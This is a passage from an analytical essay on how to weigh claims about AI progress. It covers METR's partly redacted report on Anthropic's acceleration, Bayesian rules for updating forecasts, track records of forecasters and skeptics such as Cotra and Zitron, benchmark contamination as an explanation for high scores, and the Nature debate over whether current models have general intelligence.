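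Anthropic may also have been catching up. Its acceleration looks smaller when compared with other companies' models than with its own past, and METR says the earlier growth rate may have been unusually low. OpenAI's internal version of the ECI has risen by 16.4 points a year since August 2025, only about 1.2 times as fast as Epoch AI's figure of 14 points a year for the leading models since late 2024. The economist Karthik Tadepalli checked the explanation with public data, expecting to cast doubt on METR's result, but came away convinced, according to Rodriguez.

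METR attributes about 80% of the current acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI, though with great uncertainty. On that estimate, if the pace is now 1.9 times the earlier one, it would have been only about 1.2 times without AI. METR is confident that faster growth in computing power for training was not the cause. However, according to Naam, the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano find that growth in spending and other inputs explains much of the acceleration. Estimates from Anthropic's employees don't resolve this disagreement. In informal polls, they said that the newest model made them up to 12 times as productive, but METR treated this as very weak evidence. Programmers in METR's first trial had not noticed that AI was slowing them down.

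Outsiders can't check the most important part of the argument. METR submitted a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Sam McCandlish, a co-founder of Anthropic, accepted that this makes METR's work harder to check. In a statement that ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reproduces, he argued that the details were commercially sensitive and could help other companies go faster.

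A company that can choose what to redact could leave a misleading selection, so the published evidence alone deserves caution. But METR reached its conclusion after seeing all the evidence, and it says the redacted part made it take the doubling more seriously. A reader who accepts the doubling on that basis is trusting METR's honesty and competence. METR does not accept payment for such work, according to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, but critics point out that it depends on Anthropic's cooperation for access. NDTV also mentions some disagreement within METR's team.

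Publishing the redacted data would leave part of the dispute unresolved, because Anthropic's index measures tasks that are easy to verify. Faster growth in its scores does not show that progress on messier work has sped up as much. The index can also miss progress. Rodriguez notes that math scores have not accelerated much, even though AI has begun to help solve problems that mathematicians had failed to solve for decades.

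### Whether the trends will continue

A forecast adds an assumption about future growth to the measurements, and the result depends heavily on the growth rate assumed. If the time horizon starts at one work week in September 2026 and doubles every seven months, it will reach about 11 work weeks two years later. If it doubles every 3.6 months, it will reach about 100. Both forecasts use a growth rate that METR has measured over some period.

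The growth rate may also change. METR sees a good argument that time horizons will eventually grow faster than exponentially, because an AI that could do everything people can would have no limit on the length of its tasks. But METR adds that such forecasts depend heavily on exactly how the growth speeds up, and there is little data on that. *METR Time Horizons* instead expected growth to return to a slower pace in 2026 or 2027. It argued that developers have recently gained a lot by spending more on reinforcement learning, training that rewards a model for successful attempts, and that they can't keep doing so once such training takes up a large part of their computing budget.

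The slowdown has not appeared in the scores so far, although 2027 has yet to begin. METR found no major bottleneck at Anthropic that would stop progress in the next 12 months, but its view of the possible bottlenecks changed several times during the investigation, and it is not confident in this finding. Past scores can't be used to tell which forecast is right either, because both are consistent with a steady trend until a slowdown begins.

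## Being surprised again and again in the same direction

Most people who forecast AI have revised their forecasts since 2022, more often towards faster progress than slower. Someone who doubts capability claims may have had a similar experience, with each new model impressing them a little more than they expected. One such surprise is normal, because nobody knows what the next model will do. A long series in the same direction suggests the person could have expected better models all along. The number of surprises needed to show a mistake depends on how confident the person was and whether the surprises had a common cause.

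### What people can expect to believe later

The martingale property is the rule that a rational person's expected future credence equals the present one. It follows from the laws of probability. Suppose a test of claim H will have either a good result (E) or a bad one. Then

P(H) = P(E) × P(H|E) + P(not E) × P(H|not E)

P(H|E) and P(H|not E) are the credences the person will hold after the test, so the right-hand side is their average future credence, weighted by the chance of each result. In the bookkeeping example, the reader starts at 5% and should put the probability of a good report at 18.75%. A good report raises the credence to 24%, and the lack of one lowers it to 0.6%. The weighted average is again 5%.

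This limits how often a credence can rise a long way. Suppose a person's credence in a claim is p, and the probability that it will one day reach q is r. In the cases where it does, the claim will then have a probability of q, so those cases contribute r × q to the present credence. The other cases can't contribute less than zero, so r can be at most p/q.

p ≥ r × q, so r ≤ p / q

A credence of 10% should therefore double at most half the time and reach 65% at most about 15% of the time (0.10/0.65). Someone who moves from 10% to 65% on one claim has not necessarily made a mistake, since things with a 15% chance sometimes happen. But someone who gives 10% to each of 20 claims should expect no more than about three of them ever to reach 65%. If 12 do, the original credences were probably too low.

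In 2023, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith applied this rule to his own beliefs about the dangers of AI. He had noticed that impressive new models made people, including him, more worried even when they had expected the models to improve. He argued that anyone who expects to be more convinced later should be more convinced now. In an earlier report, he had given a 5% probability to an AI catastrophe by 2070 and a 65% probability to the kind of AI that could cause one. These figures implied that he would put the danger at about 8% if such AI existed (0.05/0.65). When he imagined facing those systems, he expected to be far more worried than that, so he decided that 5% was too low.

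People who doubt AI's abilities can check themselves in the same way. Suppose someone thinks there is a 10% chance that AI can do most office work. They also think there is a 60% chance that a model will pass a certain test within a year, and that a pass would raise their 10% to 50%. These beliefs are inconsistent, because a 60% chance of moving to 50% implies that their probability should already be at least 30% (0.6 × 50%).

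Carlsmith also warned that people commonly misunderstand the rule, which is about the average of all possible revisions, so the direction of the next one can be predictable. Suppose that before METR's November report on Anthropic, a reader thought there was a 30% chance that AI would soon automate most AI research. The reader also thought there was an 80% chance that METR would find an acceleration, which would raise the estimate to 35%, and that the opposite finding would lower it to 10%.

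0.8 × 35% + 0.2 × 10% = 30%

This reader can be fairly sure of becoming more convinced and still have no reason to raise their confidence in advance, because a small chance of a large fall balances the likely small rise.

Many people shortened their forecasts after the real report. *Quickly, There’s No Time*, a post in the newsletter thezvi, described most of these revisions as right in direction but overdue, since Anthropic and OpenAI had already described their own pace. "What did you expect a METR report from inside Anthropic to say?" it asked. This criticism is fair to anyone who had been nearly certain what the report would find, but less fair to people who distrusted the companies' statements, because agreement from an outside organisation gave them new information. The post also expressed concern that some people were now overreacting.

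The rule applies only if people trust their future judgement. In Carlsmith's example, someone with a fear of flying knows that a crash will seem more likely once they are on the plane, but that is no reason to think it more likely now. Likewise, a doubter who expects an impressive demonstration to sway them may decide not to change their view in advance, provided they can explain why the demonstration would mislead them.

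### Testing a history of beliefs

The martingale property also lets us test a person's past beliefs without knowing what they should have believed. *Belief Movement, Uncertainty Reduction, & Rational Updating* (Augenblick and Rabin, 2019) does this by comparing movement with uncertainty, the same comparison that revealed overreaction in the betting markets. By the time the truth is known, the squared changes in a rational person's credence should on average add up to the initial uncertainty, p × (1 − p).

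Their example is a person who watches two tosses of a fair coin and estimates the chance of two heads. The credence starts at 25%, so the initial uncertainty is 3/16. If the first toss is tails, the credence falls to zero and stays there, so the squared changes total 1/16. If the first toss is heads, the credence rises to 50% and then goes to either 0% or 100%, so the squared changes total 1/16 + 1/4, or 5/16. The two cases are equally likely, so the average total is 3/16, which equals the initial uncertainty.

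A single history can fail the test if the person changes their mind too often. Starting from 50%, the total should exceed 2.69 less than 5% of the time. Someone who swung from 30% to 70% and back nine times would exceed it. Augenblick and Rabin also examined forecasts that more than 3,000 people made between 2011 and 2014 about nearly 300 geopolitical events. On average, they moved 20% more than they should have. People who moved too much on one event tended to do so on others.

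However, the test is poor at catching people who are always surprised in the same direction. Suppose a doubter goes from 10% to 100% in nine steps of 10 points. The squared changes add up to 9 × 0.1², or 0.09, which equals the initial uncertainty (0.1 × 0.9). For a doubter who takes 45 steps of 2 points, they add up to only 0.018. That is too little movement for the initial uncertainty, but a single history of tiny changes can never prove that a person is irrational. Augenblick and Rabin acknowledge that other tests are better at detecting a drift to one side. A doubter's simplest test is to collect many claims that once seemed 10% likely and count how many turned out to be true.

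The movement test also requires probabilities, but many AI forecasts give a date or a number of hours instead. Any series of such best guesses could be rational, however much it jumps around, because the guesses don't show how large a change the forecaster thought possible. Forecasters can show this by giving a range.

### Five surprises

A range usually consists of percentiles. If forecasters judge their own uncertainty correctly, the outcome will exceed their 80th percentile one time in five. Five independent outcomes will all do so with a probability of

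0.2⁵ = 0.00032

or about once in 3,000. Such a record would be strong evidence of a faulty method. Suppose a forecaster who habitually expects too little sees outcomes above their 80th percentile half the time. Each surprise is then 2.5 times as likely from this forecaster as from a good one, and five surprises are about 98 times as likely.

Five forecasts for the same year are rarely independent, though. If a new training method works unusually well, scores in coding, mathematics and science may all exceed expectations together. Suppose there is a 15% chance of a fast year, in which each of the five outcomes has a 90% chance of exceeding the 80th percentile of its forecast. In any other year, each has a chance of about 7.6%, which keeps its overall chance at 20%. The probability that all five exceed the 80th percentile is then about 9%, nearly 300 times as high as if they were independent.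 A forecaster who missed all five in one fast year has therefore made something closer to one mistake than to five.

The same excuse doesn't apply to forecasts made one after another. Someone who makes a new forecast every January knows how fast progress was the previous year and can take it into account. Even if fast years tend to follow fast years, a good forecaster has a one in five chance of being surprised in this way each time, given everything known by then. The probability of five such years in a row is therefore 0.00032 again. After the second or third fast year, a forecaster should no longer explain a miss by saying that progress was unusually fast.

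### Ajeya Cotra's forecast for 2026

On 14 January 2026, Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who has forecast AI for years and now works at METR, predicted the longest time horizon at a 50% success rate that any model would have by the end of the year. The best model at the time, Claude Opus 4.5, was at about five hours. Time horizons had doubled a little less than twice a year since 2019, and continuing that trend would give somewhat less than 20 hours. Cotra set her median higher, at 24 hours, because growth might have sped up. Her 20th percentile was about 15 hours and her 80th was about 40.

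On 5 March, Cotra wrote in *I underestimated AI capabilities again* that she now expected a time horizon of more than 100 hours by the end of the year. Claude Opus 4.6 had come out since her earlier forecast, and she did not take its noisy estimate of 12 hours literally. But METR's collection had 19 software tasks that it estimated would take people more than eight hours, and the model solved 14 of them at least some of the time and four reliably. Agents had also completed some very precisely specified projects that would take people weeks or months, such as porting a large computer game. With ten months of progress still to come, she no longer found it plausible that agents would fail half of all 24-hour tasks at the end of the year.

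Cotra's January forecast gave only three percentiles, but a bell curve on a logarithmic scale that fits her median and 80th percentile gives about a 1% chance of more than 100 hours. In March, she considered that outcome more likely than not. A credence of 1% should rise to 50% at most 2% of the time, so either something rare had happened or her original range was too narrow.

A narrow range seems the better explanation, because the forecast depended almost entirely on the doubling time, which was uncertain. The time horizon of Opus 4.5 would reach about 22 hours by the end of 2026 if it doubled every 196 days, the average since 2019, and about 120 hours if it doubled every 89 days, METR's estimate for the period since 2024. Cotra had considered the faster trend but allowed for only a small part of the difference. METR published the 89-day estimate two weeks after her forecast.

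So far, the outcome lies between her two forecasts. METR's latest estimate, for GPT-6 Astra, is about 40 hours, or one work week. That is well above the median of her January forecast and at its 80th percentile, but less than half of what she expected in March. Astra came out in September, and at METR's latest growth rate a model released at the end of December would reach about 85 hours, so the March forecast may be somewhat too high. METR has also changed its tasks since then, so nobody can score either forecast exactly.

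When Cotra's forecasts have been wrong, they have mostly underestimated the pace of AI progress. In 2020, she compared the computation needed to train AGI with that of the human brain and estimated that AGI would arrive around 2050. In 2022, she moved the estimate to 2040. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* examines where the original forecast went wrong. One important input was how quickly better algorithms reduce the computation needed for a given result. She based this mainly on a study of six image-recognition models, which found that the computation needed halved every 16 months.

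According to Astral Codex Ten's *Mis-estimating one parameter can ruin the whole project*, no other study of algorithmic progress existed when she made her analysis. Her choice of input is therefore understandable, but relying on a single study of six models was also a good reason to give a wide range.

Her forecasts have not all been too low. *The AI People Have Been Right a Lot* describes the predictions she and Peter Wildeford made at the end of 2024 for 2025 as "very, very accurate", with most errors being underestimates of AI companies' revenue.

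### Experts, superforecasters and the public

Larger groups have a similar record. In a 2016 survey, 352 AI researchers predicted when AI would reach 32 milestones. Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* compared their answers with events about six years later, after ChatGPT had surprised the public. Overall, it found that the experts' expectations had been "just right".

The next set of forecasts did worse. In 2022, the Forecasting Research Institute held a tournament for AI experts and superforecasters, people with an outstanding record of predicting geopolitical events. The superforecasters gave AI a 2.3% chance of a gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and the experts gave it 8.6%. Systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI reached that standard in July 2025. According to You On AI's *The 9.7 Percent*, the superforecasters had given an average probability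 of 9.7% to the progress that occurred across several AI benchmarks, and the experts had given it 24.6%.

An event with a 25% probability should happen one time in four, so the experts' average counts only slightly against them, and You On AI is wrong to say that they were off by a factor of four. The superforecasters' figure is worse, although a few benchmarks over the same three years may again amount to little more than one surprise.

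Benjamin Todd, who argued in March 2025 that AGI might well arrive by 2030, compared more recent forecasts with 18 months of progress. In *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (2026), he concludes that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress most, while AI experts underestimated it less. The leaders of AI companies were mostly too optimistic, but only slightly. Todd suggests that a person would have done well to assume that whatever these leaders promised in six months would take six to 18 months.

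Todd includes himself among those who were too slow. In 2025, he extrapolated the trend to models that could complete projects lasting several weeks by 2028. At METR's latest growth rate, time horizons would reach four work weeks in the spring of 2027. He has an interest in showing that forecasts like his were not hype, but he also criticizes his own numbers, which makes the comparison more credible.

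All the forecasts he compared covered the same 18 months, so they can't show on their own whether superforecasters have a poor method for predicting AI progress or were caught out by one period of fast progress. The earlier tournament makes a poor method more likely, because its outcomes had already shown that superforecasters underestimated AI progress, and later forecasters could have learned from that.

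Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* describes more accurate forecasts. In AI Digest's survey for 2025, the median forecast was close to the outcome on most benchmarks. The main exception was Cybench, a test of hacking skills, where the median was about 20 points too low. People who choose to answer such a survey probably follow AI closely, and they were forecasting only one year ahead. Their accuracy suggests that someone who followed the trends regularly could have avoided much of the surprise.

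The newest panel forecasts can't be scored yet. In 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked when AI would beat the best human forecasters on ForecastBench, a test of forecasting accuracy that uses superforecasters' 2024 results as its standard. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* gives the median answers as 2028 among superforecasters, 2030 among experts and 2033 among the public. Superforecasters expected the fastest progress here, so they don't always expect slower AI progress than the other groups. They may find it easier to imagine a machine doing their own work than one doing research mathematics.

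Careful forecasters have also underestimated AI companies' revenue. In *17 predictions for AI in 2026*, Lee (2025) gave an 80% chance that OpenAI and Anthropic would both reach their revenue goals for 2026. Anthropic's goal was $15 billion, but in August Reuters reported, citing a source, that its annualised revenue had passed $65 billion. Lee's prediction will be correct if OpenAI also reaches its goal, but he thought only that the companies might exceed their targets.

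### Forecasts that were too fast

The best-known forecast on the other side is *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario that the AI Futures Project published in April 2025. In it, AI takes over most AI research during 2027 and becomes superintelligent by the end of that year. When the group checked the scenario in early 2026, it found that measured progress had been about two thirds as fast as predicted. At that pace, events that the scenario places at the end of 2027 would happen in 2029.

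In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam argues that the scenario is much further off than that. He bases this on OpenAI's own data about real work, in which the length of the research tasks that its agents can complete at an 80% success rate grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than the scenario predicted. The comparison covers only four months at one company, and Naam grants that the forecasters he criticises have in many cases been "stunningly accurate".

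The AI Futures Project moved its forecast dates later during 2025 and has moved them earlier again in 2026, most recently after METR's report on Anthropic. This roughly fits the martingale property, since a forecaster who has already accounted for the known trend should be surprised sometimes by fast progress and sometimes by slow progress.

Dates on the forecasting site Metaculus have also moved later at times. During 2025, the crowd's median date for the first general AI system (AGI) moved roughly two years later. Not all of this shift is a correction, because a forecast date can move later simply as time passes. Suppose AGI has a constant 10% chance of arriving in any given year. The median wait is then 6.6 years, and it is still 6.6 years after a year without AGI. The median date therefore moves one year later for every year without AGI, even though the forecaster's view of AI hasn't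 changed. Passing time can explain about half of the shift on Metaculus, and the rest suggests that the crowd had expected AGI too soon.

By contrast, the probability someone assigns to AGI by a fixed date should fall a little in each uneventful year, and the small chance of a jump to 100% balances those falls. Someone who is repeatedly disappointed or repeatedly impressed by the pace of AI may therefore have had a sensible forecast.

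Company leaders' forecasts are hard to score because they are often vague. Comments on *The case for AGI by 2030* quote two by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic. In 2023, he said that in two or three years a model might seem like a generally well-educated person, even in an hour's conversation. That was about right, though it somewhat overestimated the models of 2025. He later predicted a "country of geniuses in a datacenter", possibly by 2026 or 2027 and almost certainly by 2030. 2026 is nearly over, and whether that forecast has come true yet depends on what counts as a country of geniuses.

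Their forecasts about society have done worse. OpenAI's head, Sam Altman, admitted in 2026 that the company had been "roughly right on technological predictions and pretty wrong on the social and economic implications". Wolfe (2026) reports in *A.I. Predictions Failing To Come True* that Amodei, who had warned that AI could eliminate half of entry-level jobs, also softened his tone. She suggests that the executives may have been wrong, may be trying not to alarm people, or may have exaggerated earlier to attract attention. Only the first would be an ordinary failed forecast, but the other two are also reasons to discount what the executives say.

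In *AI Is Looking More and More Like a Normal Technology*, Hanania thinks that people who predicted rapidly improving AI have clearly been right, and that this makes the lack of disruptive change more puzzling. A good record of predicting AI's abilities is therefore weak support for a forecast about jobs or economic growth, because jobs and growth also depend on how employers, customers and governments react.

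Self-driving cars show how long such a delay can last. Between about 2017 and 2022, many companies predicted that cars would soon drive themselves almost anywhere. Some, including Cruise, later gave up. But Lee notes that Waymo tripled its weekly rides in 2025 and began driverless operations in several new cities. People who rightly doubted the promised dates were wrong if they concluded that the technology would never work.

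### Scoring a skeptic

Ed Zitron, a writer and publicist, is one of the most widely cited AI skeptics. In *How accurate have Ed Zitron's AI skeptic predictions been?*, the programmer Dan Luu found that nearly all the predictions he checked had failed. In November 2024, Zitron called Meta "kind of a dying company", but its revenue rose from $135 billion in 2023 to $201 billion in 2025. Zitron also said that Google's chief executive deserved to be fired for forecasting 500 million users for its chatbot Gemini, which then reached 750 million.

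*Ed Zitron's AI Predictions* (Tsai, 2026) reproduces two more examples from the list. Zitron did not think the coding company Cursor could sell for as much as $10 billion, but it sold for $60 billion. He also expected the AI bubble to burst by the middle of 2026.

Most of these predictions are about business, and a company can fail even though its technology works. Zitron's statements about what AI can do are more relevant here. In December 2024, he said that generative AI products had been "trapped in amber for over a year", and in January 2026 he said that models were basically the same as a year earlier. During that year, the longest measured time horizon rose from about 40 minutes to more than five hours. Luu notes that in mid-2026 Zitron admitted to limited improvement.

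It is harder to say whether the scored predictions were fairly chosen. Luu asked ChatGPT for a list of Zitron's predictions, without specifying correct or incorrect ones, and then looked at the original posts. In some cases, he rejected an interpretation by ChatGPT that would have given Zitron another failure. He also corrected a Reddit user who had counted the collapse of OpenAI as a failed prediction. Zitron had written that OpenAI would either collapse or raise a lot more money, and it raised the money.

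But Luu did not give Zitron credit for that prediction either, because it was almost certain to come true. He also left out predictions that were too vague to test. These exclusions are reasonable, since anyone can improve their record by predicting the obvious, but they require judgement, and Luu made them when he already knew the outcomes. ChatGPT may also have picked the most famous predictions, which are likely to be the most extreme.

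His earlier review, *Futurist predictions*, had a better safeguard because he took the forecasters from Wikipedia's list of well-known futurists instead of choosing them himself. For the Zitron article, he says errors are almost certain and a team of independent raters would do the job better. The selection could change the share of failures considerably, but it is unlikely to have produced so many large ones.

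The failures are not independent, however. If a person wrongly believes that demand for AI is about to collapse, their predictions about Cursor, Gemini and OpenAI will all fail. Zitron kept making similar predictions after the earlier ones had failed, and this counts more heavily against him. In *How Accurate Have Ed Zitron's Predictions Been?*, Nick Heer points out that the failures run until November 2025. Most of the later predictions that Luu found were untestable or not yet due, so the lack of recent failures doesn't show that Zitron's judgement has improved.

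Some of Zitron's financial arguments could still prove right. A reader quoted by Tsai expects cheap open models to take business from OpenAI and Anthropic, which could then struggle to pay for their huge commitments. Zitron's stronger claim is that AI companies lose money even on paying customers. Obsolete's *Ed Zitron Just Disproved the Core Claim Behind His AI Bubble Case* argues that leaked OpenAI figures, which Zitron himself published, contradict this claim.

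Zitron's record is also a poor guide to other skeptics, because the loudest critics tend to make the most extreme predictions. In *A brief update*, Marcus lists those of his predictions that he considers confirmed, including a flood of AI-generated misinformation and deaths linked to chatbots. He chose which predictions to list, so the list can't show how often he is right. These predictions are also about harm, which a model can cause whether or not it improves.

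Doubters can make their views easier to score by saying in advance what would count against them. *2025 in AI predictions* includes a prediction that Jessica Taylor made in 2023. She gave an exact puzzle, which asked for a sequence of 20 words with certain repetitions, and predicted that by 2025 AI would probably still fail at some similar puzzle that people find easy. She later marked the prediction as false and wrote that she had underestimated progress, especially from reasoning models.

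## Explaining results away and changing the test

Taylor had described the kind of puzzle that would prove her wrong, so she had little room to argue once AI could solve it. Most doubters don't name such a test in advance. When a model does something they didn't expect, they can usually find a deflating explanation, one that doesn't credit the model with the claimed capability. For example, the answers may have leaked, or the harness may have done the hard part. Believers complain that some skeptics have been explaining results away like this for years.

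### Eight explanations at once

The complaint amounts to an argument with three premises:

- the skeptic gave a deflating explanation for every success;
- each explanation was plausible on its own;
- it is improbable that all of them are true.

The skeptic should therefore have admitted by now that some of the successes were real.

Suppose there were eight successes, and the skeptic is 60% confident in each explanation. If the explanations are independent, the probability that all eight are true is

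0.6⁸ ≈ 0.017

or 1.7%. The skeptic should expect about five of the explanations to be right and three to be wrong. Even without knowing which three, the skeptic should be 98% sure that AI has at least one of the eight abilities. Someone who is 90% confident in each explanation still has only a 43% chance of being right about all of them.

The calculation depends on independence. Suppose there is an even chance that AI testing is so lax that each explanation is 95% likely to be true, and that otherwise each is 25% likely. The average is still 60%, but the probability that all eight are true is now

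0.5 × 0.95⁸ + 0.5 × 0.25⁸ ≈ 0.33

A skeptic who blamed leaked answers all eight times needs only that one problem to be widespread to be right about every result, as with the common flaw in the bookkeeping example. If the skeptic instead blamed a leak, then the harness, then a lucky run, then an easy version of the problem, something different must have gone wrong each time, and the chance of being right about all eight is closer to the 1.7%. But when the skeptic relies on a single explanation, one good test against it weakens their case on all eight results.

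The argument also assumes that one person gave all the explanations. If eight skeptics gave one each, none of them has to defend all eight. Its conclusion is also modest, because someone can concede that AI can solve new mathematical problems without conceding that it can run an office.

### Where to put the blame

The physicist Pierre Duhem argued in 1906 that a hypothesis can never be tested in isolation, because every prediction also relies on assumptions about the instruments and the conditions. If the prediction fails, the hypothesis or at least one of the assumptions must be wrong, but the experiment doesn't show which. In 1951, the philosopher W. V. Quine extended the idea to knowledge in general, arguing that a person can keep any belief, whatever the evidence, by changing enough other beliefs.

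Astronomers have explained away unexpected observations with both good and bad results. When Uranus strayed from its predicted path, Urbain Le Verrier kept Newton's theory of gravity and assumed that an unknown planet was pulling on Uranus. In 1846, observers found Neptune close to where he had calculated. He later proposed another unknown planet, Vulcan, to explain an oddity in Mercury's orbit. Nobody ever found Vulcan, and in 1915 Einstein explained the oddity with a new theory of gravity.

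Predicting that a model without some ability will score low likewise assumes that the problems were new to the model. Suppose a reader is 90% sure that a model can't reason about unfamiliar problems and, independently, 80% sure that the test's problems were new to it. A model that can reason about unfamiliar problems, or that has seen the answers, has a 90% chance of a high score, and any other model has a 5% chance. The table shows how a high score changes the reader's credences.

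| Possibility | Before the score | After a high score |
|---|---|---|
| Can't reason, problems were new | 72% | 12.5% |
| Can't reason, answers had leaked | 18% | 56.3% |
| Can reason, problems were new | 8% | 25.0% |
| Can reason, answers had leaked | 2% | 6.3% |

The reader's credence in a leak rises from 20% to 63%, so blaming the test first is reasonable. But the reader's credence that the model can't reason falls from 90% to 69%. A skeptic who blames a leak and goes back to 90% has ignored part of the evidence.

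### Explanations that predict something

The philosopher Imre Lakatos gave a rule that distinguishes the Neptune case from the Vulcan case. In his view, scientists may protect the core of a theory by changing their other assumptions, as long as the changes make new predictions and some of them come true. He called a series of such changes progressive, and a series that only accommodates known results degenerating.

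Contamination can be a progressive explanation, because it predicts that a model's score will fall on fresh problems. In the example above, the reader's credence that the model can't reason is 69%. A low score on fresh problems would raise it to 95%, and a high score would lower it to 11%.

GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6 Astra both did much worse on ExploitBench when tested on recent, possibly harder, software flaws. This is evidence that contamination raised their original scores, but not that it explains the progress between the two models, since Astra scored seven times as high as Sol on the recent flaws.

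The fall did not appear in mathematics. The International Mathematical Olympiad sets new problems every year, and AI systems reached the gold-medal standard on the 2025 problems. The November 2026 proof of the Riemann hypothesis is an even clearer case because there was no known proof to leak, although a mathematician guided the work.

A broader deflating explanation is that language models are "stochastic parrots", which only recombine patterns from their training data. Johnson, a writer at the University of California San Diego, summarises the claim as implying that models must fail on truly new problems. A skeptic can reply that olympiad problems are new but resemble old ones. That reply can still be tested, because it implies that models will fail on problems unlike any in their training data. But if the skeptic then treats a model's success on any problem as proof that the problem resembled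 something in its training data, no result could count against the explanation.

People who believe capability claims also explain away failures, and the same rule applies to their explanations. OpenAI blamed the harness for Sol's low score on ARC-AGI-3. That explanation could have been an excuse, but it implied that Sol would do better if it could keep its reasoning between moves. When OpenAI changed that and one other setting, Sol's score nearly tripled.

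Some skeptics decide in advance that a success won't count as evidence. OpenAI's o3 scored up to 53% on the first version of ARC-AGI in ARC Prize's tests and no more than 3% on the second. The post *OpenAI's o3 model scores 3% on the ARC-AGI-2 benchmark* calls this "clear evidence" that the best models fall far short of human-level general intelligence, but adds that a human-level score would not be evidence of such intelligence. The two statements can't both be right, because if failing a test makes general intelligence less likely, passing it must make general intelligence at least slightly more likely. The two effects can differ greatly in size, though. Suppose a system with general intelligence has a 95% chance of passing and a narrower system has a 60% chance. A failure is then 8 times as likely from the narrower system, while a pass is only about 1.6 times as likely from the general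 one, so the post would be right to call a high score weak evidence.

### Moving goalposts

A skeptic who accepts a result as genuine can still decide that the test was the wrong one. Scientific American's *Each Time AI Gets Smarter, We Change the Definition of Intelligence* describes the usual accusation, that people do this whenever AI improves. Chess was treated as a sign of thinking until IBM's computer Deep Blue beat Garry Kasparov in 1997, after which it mattered much less in discussions of intelligence. When GPT-4.5 passed the Turing test in 2025, meaning that judges in text conversations could not tell it from a person, the news attracted little attention. The article cites the cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter, who has argued that people dismiss an ability as merely mechanical as soon as a machine has it, to keep humans special.

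Hofstadter's own history shows that there can be a better reason to change the test. In his 1979 book *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, he guessed that a program able to beat everyone at chess would have to be generally intelligent. Deep Blue won by searching enormous numbers of positions, and it could do nothing except play chess. Its win showed that chess does not require general intelligence, so anyone who had shared his guess would have been foolish to keep using chess as the test.

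A test usually measures something easy to measure as a proxy for something harder. Chess skill may be a fair sign of wider ability in a person who learned the game in the ordinary way, but not in a machine built only for chess. This is a case of Goodhart's law, which says that a measure becomes less reliable once people make it their target. When developers train a model for a particular benchmark, it becomes more likely to pass without having the wider ability, so a pass is weaker evidence of that ability than it was when the test was new.

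This defence is easy to abuse, because developers train for nearly every well-known test. It is more convincing if the skeptic can point to something about how the system passed, as with Deep Blue, or had already rejected the test before any machine passed it. Philosophers had criticised the Turing test for decades before 2025, so people who dismissed GPT-4.5's success on the same grounds were not changing the test. The accusation of changing the test also often treats different people as if they were one. Someone who trusted chess as a test in 1980 may never have agreed on a test with someone who asks for a great novel today.

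### The exchange in Nature

Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) argue in the *Nature* comment "Does AI already have human-level intelligence?" that skeptics demand more of machines than of people. They say general intelligence does not require perfection, mastery of every field, a humanlike mind or superhuman ability, since no person has all of these. They conclude that current language models already have general intelligence if these demands are dropped.

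Johnson describes the three tiers of evidence that Chen and colleagues use. The first is ordinary conversation. In one Turing test, judges took GPT-4.5 for the human 73% of the time, more often than they picked the real people. The second is expert work, such as gold medals at olympiads and problems at doctoral level. The third is revolutionary discovery, which few people ever achieve. Chen and colleagues hold that the best models have reached the first two tiers and that the third is not necessary. They answer the common objection that models make things up by noting that people have false memories. They answer another, that models need far more examples than a child, by arguing that a chess master who took ten years to learn is as good as one who took a single year.

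Quattrociocchi, Capraro and Marcus reverse the accusation of moving goalposts in *Rumors of AGI's arrival have been greatly exaggerated*, a reply that Nature also published and that has a longer version. They argue that AGI originally meant flexible competence in new situations, and that some people have weakened the term until high benchmark scores are enough. Benchmarks isolate narrow skills, and developers train models on similar material. In 1964, pigeons learned to pick out photographs with people in them, even photographs they hadn't seen before, but nobody concluded that they could reason.

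They also cite an experiment in which language models judging news sources often reached the same verdicts as people but stayed confident where the evidence was thin or conflicting, while people became more cautious. This is their best evidence, because a system that doesn't notice weak evidence will make mistakes that a test of its verdicts alone can miss. Their economic evidence is weaker. They cite a forecast that AI will raise productivity by no more than 0.66% over ten years, but that forecast depends on how firms use AI as well as on what AI can do. They also rely on 2023 analyses of jobs, which are too old to show what models could do in 2026.

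They object to judging intelligence by behaviour without looking at the process behind it. This is in tension with the definition they prefer, by Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter, which measures intelligence by how well an agent achieves goals in a wide range of environments. Under that definition, a strange process matters only if it leads to worse results somewhere, and a broad enough set of tests could reveal those results.

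The philosopher Tim Maudlin makes a more radical objection in the comments on Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*. He argues that a look-up table storing a reply to every possible message could pass any typed test without being intelligent. He accepts that people judge each other by behaviour, but they do so knowing that the other person has a human brain. He compares this to buying apples, where a quick look is normally enough to tell that an apple is real, but not for someone who knows that many people have been working hard to make fake ones. When another reader asked whether any output could persuade him on its own, Maudlin said it could not.

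Maudlin's argument gives good reason to doubt that a score proves intelligence, but it doesn't count against claims about capability. A look-up table that always gave the right tax advice would be able to give tax advice, whether or not it was intelligent. Much of the *Nature* exchange is therefore about the word "intelligent", and people who agree on which tasks a model can do may still disagree about whether the word applies. *Turing cycles* (2026), another reply to Chen and colleagues, objects more to their question than to their argument, and notes that they slip from general intelligence to AGI as if the two were the same. A reader on Daily Nous found a similar slip. Chen and colleagues first define general intelligence as the ability to do almost all cognitive tasks that a human can do, but later call it biased to require tasks that need a body. This lowers the standard partway through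 the argument, much as skeptics sometimes raise it after a success.

Some evidence has since emerged on the part of the dispute that concerns ability. Quattrociocchi and colleagues emphasise flexibility in new situations, and the leading models' failure on ARC-AGI-3 in March 2026 fits their view. A skeptic who took that result as support should count Astra's far higher score in September as evidence against that view, though not conclusive evidence, because the games are closed and simple.

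### Accepting the trend and doubting the consequences

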